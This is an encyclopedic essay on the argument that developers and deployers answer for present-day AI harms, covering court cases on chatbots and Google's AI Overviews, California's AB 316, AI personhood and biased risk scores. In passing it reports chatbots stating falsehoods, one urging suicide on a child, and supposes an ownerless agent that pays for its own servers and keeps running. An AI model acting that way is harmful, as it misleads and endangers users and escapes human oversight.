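# Present-day AI harms and the responsibility of developers and deployers

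## The argument and the terms it uses

The argument from present-day harm is a position in the debate over how governments should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want policy to begin with harms that AI systems have already helped to cause, such as wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and fake pornography of real people. They want the people and companies that build and use these systems to be held responsible for those harms. The main rival position starts from the fear that future AI systems will escape human control, or even wipe out humanity. A *present-day harm* is a documented harm that has already happened, rather than a predicted one.

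Supporters have mostly made their case in open letters, magazine articles and a popular book, where nobody numbers premises. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI policy should start from harms that people have already documented.
2. Those harms result from human choices in the design and deployment of AI systems.
3. The people who made those choices had enough control and knowledge to answer for them.
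4. An AI system cannot answer for anything.

Legal duties and liability therefore belong with developers, who make AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them.

Premise 1 is about priorities and can be accepted or rejected separately from the rest of the argument. Someone who worries about human extinction can still agree that a bank should answer for its lending software, and someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can still doubt that the bank's managers knew enough to deserve blame. The other three premises concern who is responsible. They are that people made the choices, that those people were in a position to know better, and that the machine is not a candidate for responsibility.

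### Where the argument came from

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. Part of their worry was about the machines themselves, and they asked whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023).

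The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental harms and built-in biases of large language models, the text-producing programs behind chatbots. The people who wrote the paper were displeased. Margaret Mitchell, one of them, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." On 31 March she and the other listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, published a reply through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

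That reply contains most of the argument. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says in its summary that the harms are already happening and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", which covers premise 2 and suggests premise 1. The harms it names, as quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, are the exploitation of workers, large-scale data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Premise 4 and much of the conclusion come in one sentence, which Axbom (2023) reprinted: "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

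(Note the drift. In the summary the culprits are those who *deploy* the systems, and in the sentence on accountability they are those who *build* them. For an open letter this hardly matters. It matters a good deal once a builder and a deployer are in court, each pointing at the other.)

The two camps were closer than their tone suggests. The pause letter also argued that somebody should check the choices companies were making, and said that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The DAIR statement agreed with some of the measures in the letter, but rejected the picture of "powerful digital minds" as the thing to regulate and the idea that society must adapt to a technological future already on its way. It described the race to build larger models as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive", which could therefore be made differently.

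Two months later, the signatories of a shorter and starker text asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that they included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, answered in *Scientific American* in August with "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and they urged policymakers to rely on peer-reviewed research into such harms. They also wrote that language models have no understanding of text, let alone an ability to reason. That description fits the models of 2026 badly, but the four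 premises do not depend on it, because one company still sells the model and another still deploys it, however well it reasons.

Bender and Hanna begin *The AI Con* (2025) with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked the guests for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability that machines will kill everyone. The answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna contrast these estimates with the arrests of two Detroit residents. In January 2020, police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because face-recognition software had matched his driving-licence photograph to a frame from a shop theft that someone else committed. In 2023, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar match. Bender and Hanna call p(doom) a ruse that distracts people from such cases.

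The cases are solid evidence that the harms exist, but proving distraction would require showing that talk of extinction drew attention or money away from people like Williams. The 2023 article offers little support for that. It cites AI companies' voluntary commitments to President Biden, and Bender and Hanna read the wording of those commitments as a hint at apocalypse. Premise 1 does not depend on the distraction claim, though, since one might start from documented harms simply because the evidence about them is better. Bender and Hanna do not want to merge the two agendas. *‘The AI Con’ should be required reading on AI fears* (Hughey, 2025) quotes them as writing that joining forces with AI safety researchers would mean "constantly having to fight for the very validity of the issues" they work on. Bender was still making the same case to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's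 *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

### A refused loan

Bender and Hanna count loan approval among the consequential decisions that organisations now automate, and it makes a convenient example because it is familiar. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm. A loan officer enters an application, the model returns a low score, and the bank refuses the loan.

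The software firm is the *developer*, the person or organisation that designs, trains or substantially modifies an AI system. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that applies the system to other people or offers it to them. The loan officer is the *user*, the individual who operates the system or gives it instructions. The applicant, who bears the harm, is none of these. With a chatbot, the user is often also the person harmed, as when a customer types in a question and gets a bad answer.

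One organisation can hold several roles. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives the example of OpenAI, which both develops and deploys ChatGPT. When OpenAI builds a customer-service chatbot for an insurer, OpenAI is the developer and the insurer is the deployer. The bank would also become a developer if its staff retrained the purchased model on the bank's own records, because retraining substantially modifies the model.

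Who, then, is responsible for the refusal? The word has at least four meanings here, and they give different answers.

*Causal responsibility* means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. The firm, the bank, the officer and the model all contributed, and perhaps also a credit agency with an out-of-date file. The model contributed in the way that a faulty wire contributes to a fire. Premise 4 therefore cannot mean that AI systems don't cause things.

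*Moral responsibility* is being a fit target of blame or praise. People usually take it to require control over the act and knowledge of what one is doing, and these are the two conditions in premise 3. The loan officer may lack control, if the bank forbids her to overrule the score. The firm's engineers may lack knowledge, if the model is unfair to seasonal workers and they never found out. (Not looking can be blameworthy in itself, which is one reason why premise 3 is harder to knock down than it first appears.)

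*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. The bank might owe the applicant and a regulator an explanation even if nobody there did anything wrong, because they need the explanation to find that out. Judging conduct also requires criteria. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) uses standards of care for this purpose, meaning the practices that engineers expect of sound work. For AI, these include audits and frameworks for the appropriate use of data.

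*Liability* is the legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty for it. It doesn't always require blame, because some laws make a company pay however careful it was. An engineer who knew of a flaw can also be to blame even if the sales contract protects the firm from liability.

Buying the model from outside makes it harder to see who is accountable. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender takes up four reasons for this from a 1996 analysis by Helen Nissenbaum, and all four would apply at the bank. So many people had a part in the model that none of them seems answerable, which is the problem of *many hands*. The software licence disclaims liability. Everyone regards bugs as normal in software. And the loan officer tells the applicant that the computer turned her down. Bender considers accountability in such cases "harder to trace (though no less present)".

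Ordinary wording can help the bank here, because "the algorithm rejected you" doesn't mention the bank. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), humanlike descriptions of AI in policy documents can shift perceived agency away from developers and deployers.

### A weak reading and a strong one

Premise 4 is ambiguous, but the credit-scoring example makes this easy to miss because nobody would hold the model itself responsible. On a *weak* reading, humans are responsible for the harms of today's AI systems. On a *strong* reading, only humans can ever be responsible for harm that AI does, whatever AI systems become.

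Supporters often write as if they held the strong reading. DAIR's sentence about artifacts and builders, for example, is not limited to current systems. But the reasons supporters give mostly concern systems that exist. Bender argues that people make sense of language by imagining a mind behind it, that they do this by reflex even when a program produced the text, and that current chatbots have no such mind. If she is right about every system now on sale, the weak reading follows. The strong reading needs a reason that also covers systems nobody has built yet. Supporters would have to show, for instance, that no machine could ever get from operational autonomy (carrying out steps without a human directing each one) to moral autonomy (acting on principles that it has reflected on and endorsed).

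One could also defend the strong reading as a rule for people that makes no prediction about machines. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that the chatbot Diella would count as a cabinet minister and that the government would use it to make decisions in public tenders, with the stated goal of avoiding corruption. Bender objects that awarding a tender very probably takes judgment, and that officials who accept the program's output as the decision are shirking a duty that voters gave them. Much of that objection would still apply if Diella were far more capable. If officials can name a machine as the responsible party, they can shift blame onto it, and a legislature might want to prevent that no matter how the machine works inside.

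The weak reading is enough for a law about the loan model. The conclusion about developers and deployers follows if present systems cannot answer for themselves, so a lawmaker can accept it without taking a position on the systems of 2040.

### Six routes to harm

How far premise 2 holds depends on how the harms happen. Hoffmann studied this using the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of press reports that covered more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. She reviewed over 200 cases and derived six "mechanisms" of harm from them, three intentional and three unintentional, then checked these against a new random sample of 200. The table illustrates the mechanisms with invented cases involving the bank.

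| Mechanism | What goes wrong | At the bank | Fit with premise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system for a harmful purpose | The firm builds the model to turn away one ethnic group | Easy |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with it, against the developer's intentions | A loan officer enters false incomes for people he dislikes | Poor |
| Attack on an AI system | A cyberattack changes what the system does | A hacker makes the model reject a whole town | Poor |
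| AI failure | The system errs, malfunctions or gives biased output | The model reads a blank field as an unpaid debt | Fair |
| Failure of human oversight | People who should catch the errors let them through | The reviewer of refusals signs every one | Good, in most cases |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its setting | An accurate model replaces the interview where applicants could explain a gap in earnings | Easy |

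Harm by design is harm that a product causes by doing what its developer built it to do, as when an app turns a photograph of a schoolgirl into a fake nude.

Integration harm fits the argument nearly as well, which is more surprising because nobody intends it. Starbucks introduced scheduling software that matched shifts to predicted store traffic. Employees got constantly changing shifts, often at short notice, and weekly hours that varied dramatically. There was no malfunction or attacker, so only the decision to run the shops this way explains the harm. Premise 3 fits the case less well. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause its staff hardship, so the company's blame depends on what it should have foreseen.

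When human oversight of a system fails, the trouble often began earlier, with decisions about how to design or use the system. The testing company ETS used voice-recognition software to catch people who had sent a stand-in to an English test for UK visas. Over three years, the software flagged 97 percent of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid, but the reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. The reviewers made bad calls, but somebody also decided to keep using software that flagged nearly every recording. Crash investigators found a similar problem in the design of driver-assistance systems, some of which handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact.

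AI failure is the largest group, with 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, so the argument depends heavily on it. Although the errors are unintended, people decide whether to rely on a system and how thoroughly to test it. In Arkansas, an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people miscalculated the entitlement of more than 19 percent of those in the programme, and neither the state agency nor the vendor found the mistake until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Premise 2 covers this kind of choice about checking. But Hoffmann allows that the available evaluation methods may not yet be good enough to catch some failures, even when people use them. In that case, a human choice still lies behind the harm, but the knowledge that premise 3 requires may be missing. This could open a *responsibility gap*, in which a harm calls for someone to answer for it but nobody meets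 the conditions for being responsible.

Misuse and attacks fit the argument worst, because the person who intends the harm is a user or an outsider, and premise 2 mentions only design and deployment. In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with a speech program from the company ElevenLabs. The company's decision to offer the program and the users' malice were both causes, but the users had far more control over what the voices said. Developers can add safeguards, but a filter that stops a model from writing phishing emails will probably also block some honest emails, because the model lacks the context to distinguish a scammer from a legitimate salesperson. In cases of misuse or attack, a supporter of the argument has to show that the developer's or deployer's earlier choice was itself bad.

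The database's limits also bear on premise 1. Because it relies on journalists, it over-represents harms that make news, and Hoffmann suspects that it therefore undercounts integration harm. It also misses harms that do not occur as separate events. She mentions energy consumption and the effects of AI companions on human relationships, and the concentration of power that worried the DAIR authors in 2023 would be just as hard to log as an incident. In 48 of the 200 sampled cases, she could not tell harm by design, which the developer intends, from misuse, where only the user intends the harm, because outsiders could not see which model was involved or what its developer had built it for.

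## Whether an AI system can itself be the responsible party

Under Premise 4, an AI system cannot be held responsible for anything. Companies have tested this in court by blaming their chatbots for giving customers false information. Judges in Canada and Germany rejected that defense, and California passed a statute against it. Some scholars, however, make a serious case that some machines should themselves be held responsible for harm.

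### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Operational autonomy, the ability to work without step-by-step direction, comes in degrees. A thermostat has a little, while an *AI agent*, a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on other computer systems or the world, can have a great deal. Moral autonomy, the ability to act on principles of one's own, is one reason people blame a cashier who steals but not a till that miscounts.

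Suppose a travel firm sells an agent that books trips overnight. A customer wants to go to Birmingham in England, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket to Birmingham, Alabama. No human chose that flight, so the agent had operational autonomy. It doesn't follow that the agent had principles about spending other people's money, and letting it run unattended for longer would not supply them. (Models in 2026 can write at length about such principles. Whether that amounts to reflecting on them and endorsing them is a hard question, but the number of hours a program runs without supervision has no bearing on it.)

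Supporters of the argument from present-day harm can argue that "the system acted autonomously" is misleading because of this ambiguity. The statement is true in the operational sense, but listeners understand it in the moral sense. It also leaves out the human decisions. In the Birmingham case, the firm chose the lowest fare as the objective, allowed the agent to charge a card without asking, and decided how much testing was enough before releasing the product.

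The Children's Advocacy Institute's *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to California's governor, describes a chatbot from the company Glimpse AI that urged suicide on a user who had identified as a child. When a researcher complained, the company declined to act, calling moderation of such talk "censorship" of its "AI's language and thoughts". Whether or not the chatbot has thoughts, people at the company made that decision.

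All this shows that human decisions lie behind autonomous behaviour, which is premise 2. It doesn't show that the people who made those decisions could have known the results, as premise 3 requires. Defendants who argue that they could not have known have a different and usually better defence than those who blame the machine.

### Chatbots on company websites

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy required him to apply before flying, so it refused him the discount. He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the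 correct policy.

The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02 in damages and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) reprints a BBC account of the decision, in which tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that it "should be obvious to Air Canada" that the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has become the standard citation on this point, although it is a small-claims ruling that binds no other court. Rivers did not need a theory of machine responsibility to reach his decision, because the chatbot was part of the website.

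Aesthetify, a German company that offers beauty treatments, argued the point much more fully. The two doctors who manage it are known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 somebody asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes, and in reply to further questions it gave them two other specialist titles, neither of which exists in Germany. The doctors had no such qualification. Each of the three false answers ended by offering an appointment, which suggests that someone had set the chatbot the objective of getting bookings.

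Aesthetify pleaded that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so its answers did not result from any human decision. It added that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, bad training data or a missing safeguard had caused the error. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own website texts, which were accurate on this point.

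The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. In the judgment, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the court accepts that no human willed the individual answers. But the company had decided to use this chatbot in this configuration, and it could limit what the chatbot told people. As evidence, the court cited the changes the company made after a consumer association complained. The company had the chatbot instructed to respond neutrally to any question containing *Facharzt* (medical specialist) and added a filter to suppress the word in answers. The court also relied on an earlier case about software that assembles contracts from a customer's inputs. In that case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the contracts as the conduct of the company behind the software, although no employee had handled them.

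The law firm MME (2026) concludes that correct programming is no defence. Another firm, DLA Piper (2026), notes that Aesthetify's attempt to treat the chatbot as a third party resembles Air Canada's.

The court's evidence, a filter that worked in late April, shows only that the company could control this topic once it knew about the problem. It does not show that anyone could have predicted the problem in March. Control after the fact is enough to support the court's order to stop making false claims, but blaming the two doctors would require more than that.

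### Google's AI Overviews

The best-known German case concerns an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In January 2026 somebody searched for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house, with the word *Betrugsmasche* (scam), which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The overview began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, and connected it to subscription traps run by other firms. The publishers had no link to those firms, and the first source it cited was a law firm's warning about somebody else.

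The publishers complained to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred the publishers to a web form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text.

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court (LG München I, 2026) held that the overviews were Google's own statements. The ruling depended largely on a distinction in German law between direct and indirect interferers. A search engine that only lists links is an indirect interferer and has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A direct interferer caused the harm by its own conduct and must stop, whether or not it was at fault. Google wanted to be treated as an indirect interferer and relied on two Federal Court of Justice decisions, one on search results and one on autocomplete.

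The court gave several reasons for refusing. The overview answered the query in its own words and under its own headings, including a section of advice on what to do about the scam. Above all, the court said, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. In the court's view, Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

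The earlier decisions had spared search engines because nobody could use the internet without them and because their operators cannot investigate every page they list. Neither reason applied to the overviews, because people can find things from links alone and Google can compare an overview with the linked pages without contacting anyone. The court also considered that the injured publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims, so nobody would be liable if Google was not.

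That last step closely fits the argument from present-day harm. The judges treated a possible responsibility gap as a reason to place the duty on the company that offers the system.

Google also argued that users know better than to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker is still liable for a false statement when readers could have discovered the truth with more research, and that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. German free speech law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave this one less weight because it came from an algorithm and expressed no person's conviction, which made the accusation easier to prohibit.

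The order is narrower than the headlines about it. The preliminary injunction forbids Google from repeating eight listed claims about the publishing house, and seven about its subsidiary, as they appeared in those overviews. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, and the ban also applies outside Germany. The order awards no damages and does not forbid AI Overviews, and the court did not decide whether Google must check a text before anyone complains. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the publishers also lost on two points, because they had not shown that a reported tie to a debt collector was false and because another claim they objected to appeared in neither overview.

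Google plans to appeal and calls the errors "specific and narrow", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. No court appears to have decided an appeal by early December 2026.

Other German courts had already moved in the same direction, a pattern Vetrugno calls "convergence" in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* He cites a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle in September 2025 and a Hamburg court that applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication the same month. The Frankfurt claimant lost, however, because the disputed overview was not false. The Hamm court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationwide.

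Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), rejected a claim by part of a perfume group against a search engine operator whose AI had named cheap imitations of the group's perfumes when users asked for them. The Berlin judges held that the operator does not steer the content of such texts and only creates the technical conditions for presenting other people's content. The Munich court had said nearly the opposite about control. The law firm Grünecker prefers the Berlin view, and its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) warns that attributing every generated answer to the provider could greatly expand liability and encourage excessive filtering.

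Both rulings can probably stand. The Berlin case was about trademarks, where the test under EU law is whether a company uses a sign in its own commercial communication. The underlying websites in that case did compare the perfumes, whereas the Munich overviews invented a connection. Neither court held the AI responsible, so the conflict matters less for premise 4 than it first appears. The Berlin judges attributed the content to the websites, so their ruling casts doubt instead on the argument's conclusion that the deployer should answer for it.

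### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (AGORA's *California AB 316*, 2025, a copy from a database of AI laws). The law applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm, which includes developers, deployers and users.

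Defendants may still raise any other defence. In the previous section's example, a bank refused a loan because the credit-scoring model it had bought returned a low score. If the applicant sues in California, the bank may not argue that the model turned her down by itself. It may still argue that she would have been refused anyway because she failed to meet an income rule (causation), that nobody could have expected an error of this kind (foreseeability), or that the software firm concealed a known flaw (the fault of others). A second subsection of the statute expressly preserves these three defences.

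Legislators added that subsection late. In June 2025 the bill contained only the prohibition, and two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an automated system behaved. The California Senate Judiciary Committee thought this fear was misplaced, since plaintiffs would still have to prove their whole case and defendants could still rebut it. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, the opposition disappeared after the amendment and the vote was unanimous.

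The law may have changed very little. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and one supporting group stressed that the bill would not make it easier for victims to prove their case. The sponsors mainly wanted to prevent years of litigation over a novel theory. They compared AI to a dangerous dog, whose negligent owner cannot blame the dog for a bite.

The statute also shows how independent premise 4 is of premise 1. In their letter supporting the bill, the sponsors cite both reports of chatbots harming children and warnings that AI may kill everyone on Earth, so both sides of the 2023 quarrel could have signed it. Because the prohibition has no upper limit on capability, future defendants will not be able to escape it by showing that the system was highly capable. The statute therefore enacts the version of the strong reading that works as a rule for people.

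### The comparison with an employee

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) states a general principle behind these cases: "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". He argues that the law should treat them that way. A company is liable for mistakes made by people it hires to write summaries, and it has to honour contracts its representatives sign. If using software removed these obligations, businesses would have a reason to replace careful people with careless machines, which would be cheaper and would also free the employer from responsibility.

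The incentive argument is strong, and it does not depend on any view about machine minds. Schneier accepts that liability may be a heavy burden. He estimates that AI Overviews with a ten percent error rate would produce 16,000 faulty summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every Google search returns an overview, but even a small fraction of it would be a lot. If liability forces Google to make such errors very rare, he thinks that would be a good outcome.

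The comparison with human staff is weaker when it comes to employers' liability. In many legal systems, an employer is liable for an employee's carelessness because the *employee* committed a wrong in the course of the job. An AI system owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no wrong for which the employer could be liable. A court must then either ask whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless, and hold the deployer liable on that basis, or look for carelessness in the company's own conduct. The second route will be harder for victims, since a system can make a terrible mistake even when the company that owns it has been careful.

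Employers can also sometimes avoid liability when an employee is on personal business, like a driver who borrows the delivery van for a friend's wedding. If judges applied that exception to software, a company could again use its agent's autonomy as an excuse, by arguing that the agent had strayed from its task. The exception makes sense for the driver because he has a private life and purposes of his own, but an agent that strays is still using the permissions its deployer gave it.

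An employee who does serious harm may lose her job, her licence or her freedom, and she can refuse an illegal order partly because she knows this. The prospect of such losses does not restrain today's AI systems, so the threat of liability can only work by influencing the people who build and use them.

Finally, human employees have no equivalent of an AI developer, which can supply the same system to a thousand firms and alter every copy overnight. Schneier's principle covers the deployer but not the developer. It is also sometimes unclear who the deployer is. Schneier mentions a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal agents that make purchases for people, and asks whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase that a customer didn't want. OpenAI could also be considered the deployer, as could the customer if "deploys" includes switching an agent on.

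### Legal persons without minds

The case for premise 4 looks good so far, but an opponent can reply that many things without minds are liable for harm. Companies, for example, own property, sign contracts and pay damages. In law, a *person* is anything that can hold rights and duties, and legislators have created artificial persons for centuries. If a company can be liable without a mind, then lacking a mind doesn't prevent an AI system from being liable either, though it may be a reason not to *blame* the system.

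Supporters of the strong reading therefore need another objection to legal personhood for AI. They can base one on two practical questions: what the system could pay or lose, and whether its personhood would shield its owner from liability.

A company does well on the first question, because it has capital and earns money. On the second, it does shield its owners, since shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Legislators accepted this to encourage investment, and they added safeguards such as published accounts and duties for directors. Courts will sometimes hold the people who control a sham company liable. Although a company has no mind, a fine on it still affects people, because managers must answer for it and shareholders lose money.

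The best-known proposal to give machines a similar status came from the European Parliament. In February 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. The idea is attractive because it would solve the problem of many hands. A person injured by a robot would have a single defendant and would not need to find out which of the many engineers, suppliers and operators had made the mistake.

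But it does badly on both questions. A robot has only the money that somebody gives it, so the owner or manufacturer would have to pay into a fund or buy insurance. The Parliament's list of options already included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, which would pay the victim just as quickly without creating a new kind of legal person. If the victim could claim only from the robot, the owner's liability would be limited to the deposit. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament took the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

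In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate. They work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in whether AI systems can be held responsible. On their view, a society could make an AI agent subject to sanctions, for example, without giving it a vote or settling whether it is conscious.

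Their hardest case is an agent designed to earn enough money to pay for its own servers. The owner dies, the agent keeps running, and years later it causes harm, leaving the victim with no obvious person to sue. They find a precedent in maritime law, where a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay the judgment if the owner does not come forward to satisfy the claim. The rule exists because ships can do great damage while their owners are abroad behind shell corporations, and it does not depend on the ship being conscious. By analogy, a court could seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software.

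This does better on the first question than the European proposal did, because the agent has its own money. But the software is a weaker target than a ship, which is a single object in a harbour, because anyone with a copy of an agent can restart it elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty and want agents to have a stable "address", such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic identity. That would help with agents whose makers cooperate, but a court is least likely to need an address for those agents.

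The comparison with ships gives a mixed answer to the second question. Arresting a ship deprives its owner of a valuable asset, so in this respect the ship's legal status does not protect the owner. But American law has also let shipowners cap many claims at the vessel's value after the accident, which may be close to nothing if the ship sank. Personhood for an AI agent could limit its owner's liability in the same way. If an agent truly has no owner, there is no owner to protect, and personhood would only add a defendant where the victim would otherwise have none. However, owners would then have a reason to become hard to find. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the agent's liability add to human liability rather than replace it, and by requiring anyone who launches an ownerless agent to register and fund it first.

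California's AB 316 lets a defendant point to the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". If an AI agent became a legal person, a defendant might try to assign it a share of the blame under that clause, and a court would have to decide whether the statute's ban on the autonomy defence still prevented this. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted the legal scholar Michael Duffy on the general risk that those who profited from developing AI could avoid liability for it.

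A third proposal is to impose legal duties directly on AI agents without making them defendants. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders from their principals, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. Current models can reason about statutes in ordinary language, so nobody would have to translate the criminal code into software. The proposal addresses a gap in the comparison between AI agents and employees, since an employee may refuse a boss's order to falsify records but an agent that simply obeys would carry it out.

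Such an agent doesn't need money to pay or anything to lose, because the duty works mainly as a standard for building it. If the agent breaks the law, the remedy is to retrain or withdraw it, and a regulator would order a company to do so. The duty would not by itself shield anyone, provided that human liability stays in place beside it. A company could be tempted to treat a certified law-following agent as proof that the company itself had taken care, and to blame the agent for any violation. A court that followed the reasoning in Hamm would then ask who had set the agent's limits.

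## Discriminatory decisions: choosing what a system predicts and how it is used

Organisations use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a fraud investigator. Typically, a developer collects records of past cases and uses them to fit a statistical model that predicts some outcome. The model gives each new person a score, and the deployer acts on it.

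According to premise 2, when such a system treats one group worse than another, the difference results from human choices. This is easier to check for discriminatory decisions than for most AI harms because the choices come in a fairly fixed order. Someone picks the outcome to predict, then the data, then the cut-off score. Someone also decides what human reviewers do and how a person can appeal. Bias can enter at any of these points, even if the developers never recorded anyone's race.

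### The outcome

Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such product at a large teaching hospital. They had the risk scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, so they could compare each score with how ill the patient really was. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

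Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The developer had left race out of the inputs. The problem came from what the software predicted, which was the cost of a patient's care over the following year. At the same level of illness, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had worse access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed the problem.

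Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14 percent of the top 3 percent of patients when the model predicted total cost, and almost 27 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then worked with them on records of 3.7 million patients across the country. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced their measure of bias by 84 percent.

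The case strongly supports premise 2, since changing one human decision removed much of the disparity. It gives weaker support to premise 3, which requires that the people responsible knew enough. Cost was a reasonable target, because billing records are tidy and hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. Nobody showed that the developer knew about the effect on Black patients. But the result has been widely known since 2019, so a developer who predicts cost today and calls it medical need can't easily claim ignorance.

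### The data

Records of past decisions reflect the habits of the people who made them. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men. The company abandoned the tool after its engineers noticed that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club".

Some data are missing because of past decisions. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the people it turned away would have. If its loan officers used to refuse applicants from one district, the records contain few repayments from that district, and a model trained on those records is unlikely to correct the officers' mistakes.

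Deleting the column for race or age often changes a system's decisions less than hoped, because other columns contain much of the same information. A postcode can be a proxy for race, and age can be estimated from a graduation year. A developer who also deletes race and age from the test data can no longer measure whether the system treats racial or age groups differently.

### The cut-off, and how American law counts

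Suppose an employer scores every applicant and interviews those above 70. Of 100 men who apply, 48 pass, and of 100 women, 30 pass. The women's pass rate is 0.30 / 0.48 = 0.625 times the men's.

In 1978, US federal agencies adopted a guideline under which a pass rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another's generally counts as evidence of *disparate impact*, meaning discrimination shown by unequal results for a protected group, without proof of intent. If 48 of 100 men pass a test, at least 39 of 100 women would have to pass to meet the guideline. The guideline is a rule of thumb, and courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If only 30 of the women passed, a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. If 24 of 50 men and 15 of 50 women passed, the ratio would be the same, but the evidence would be much weaker because the groups are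 smaller.

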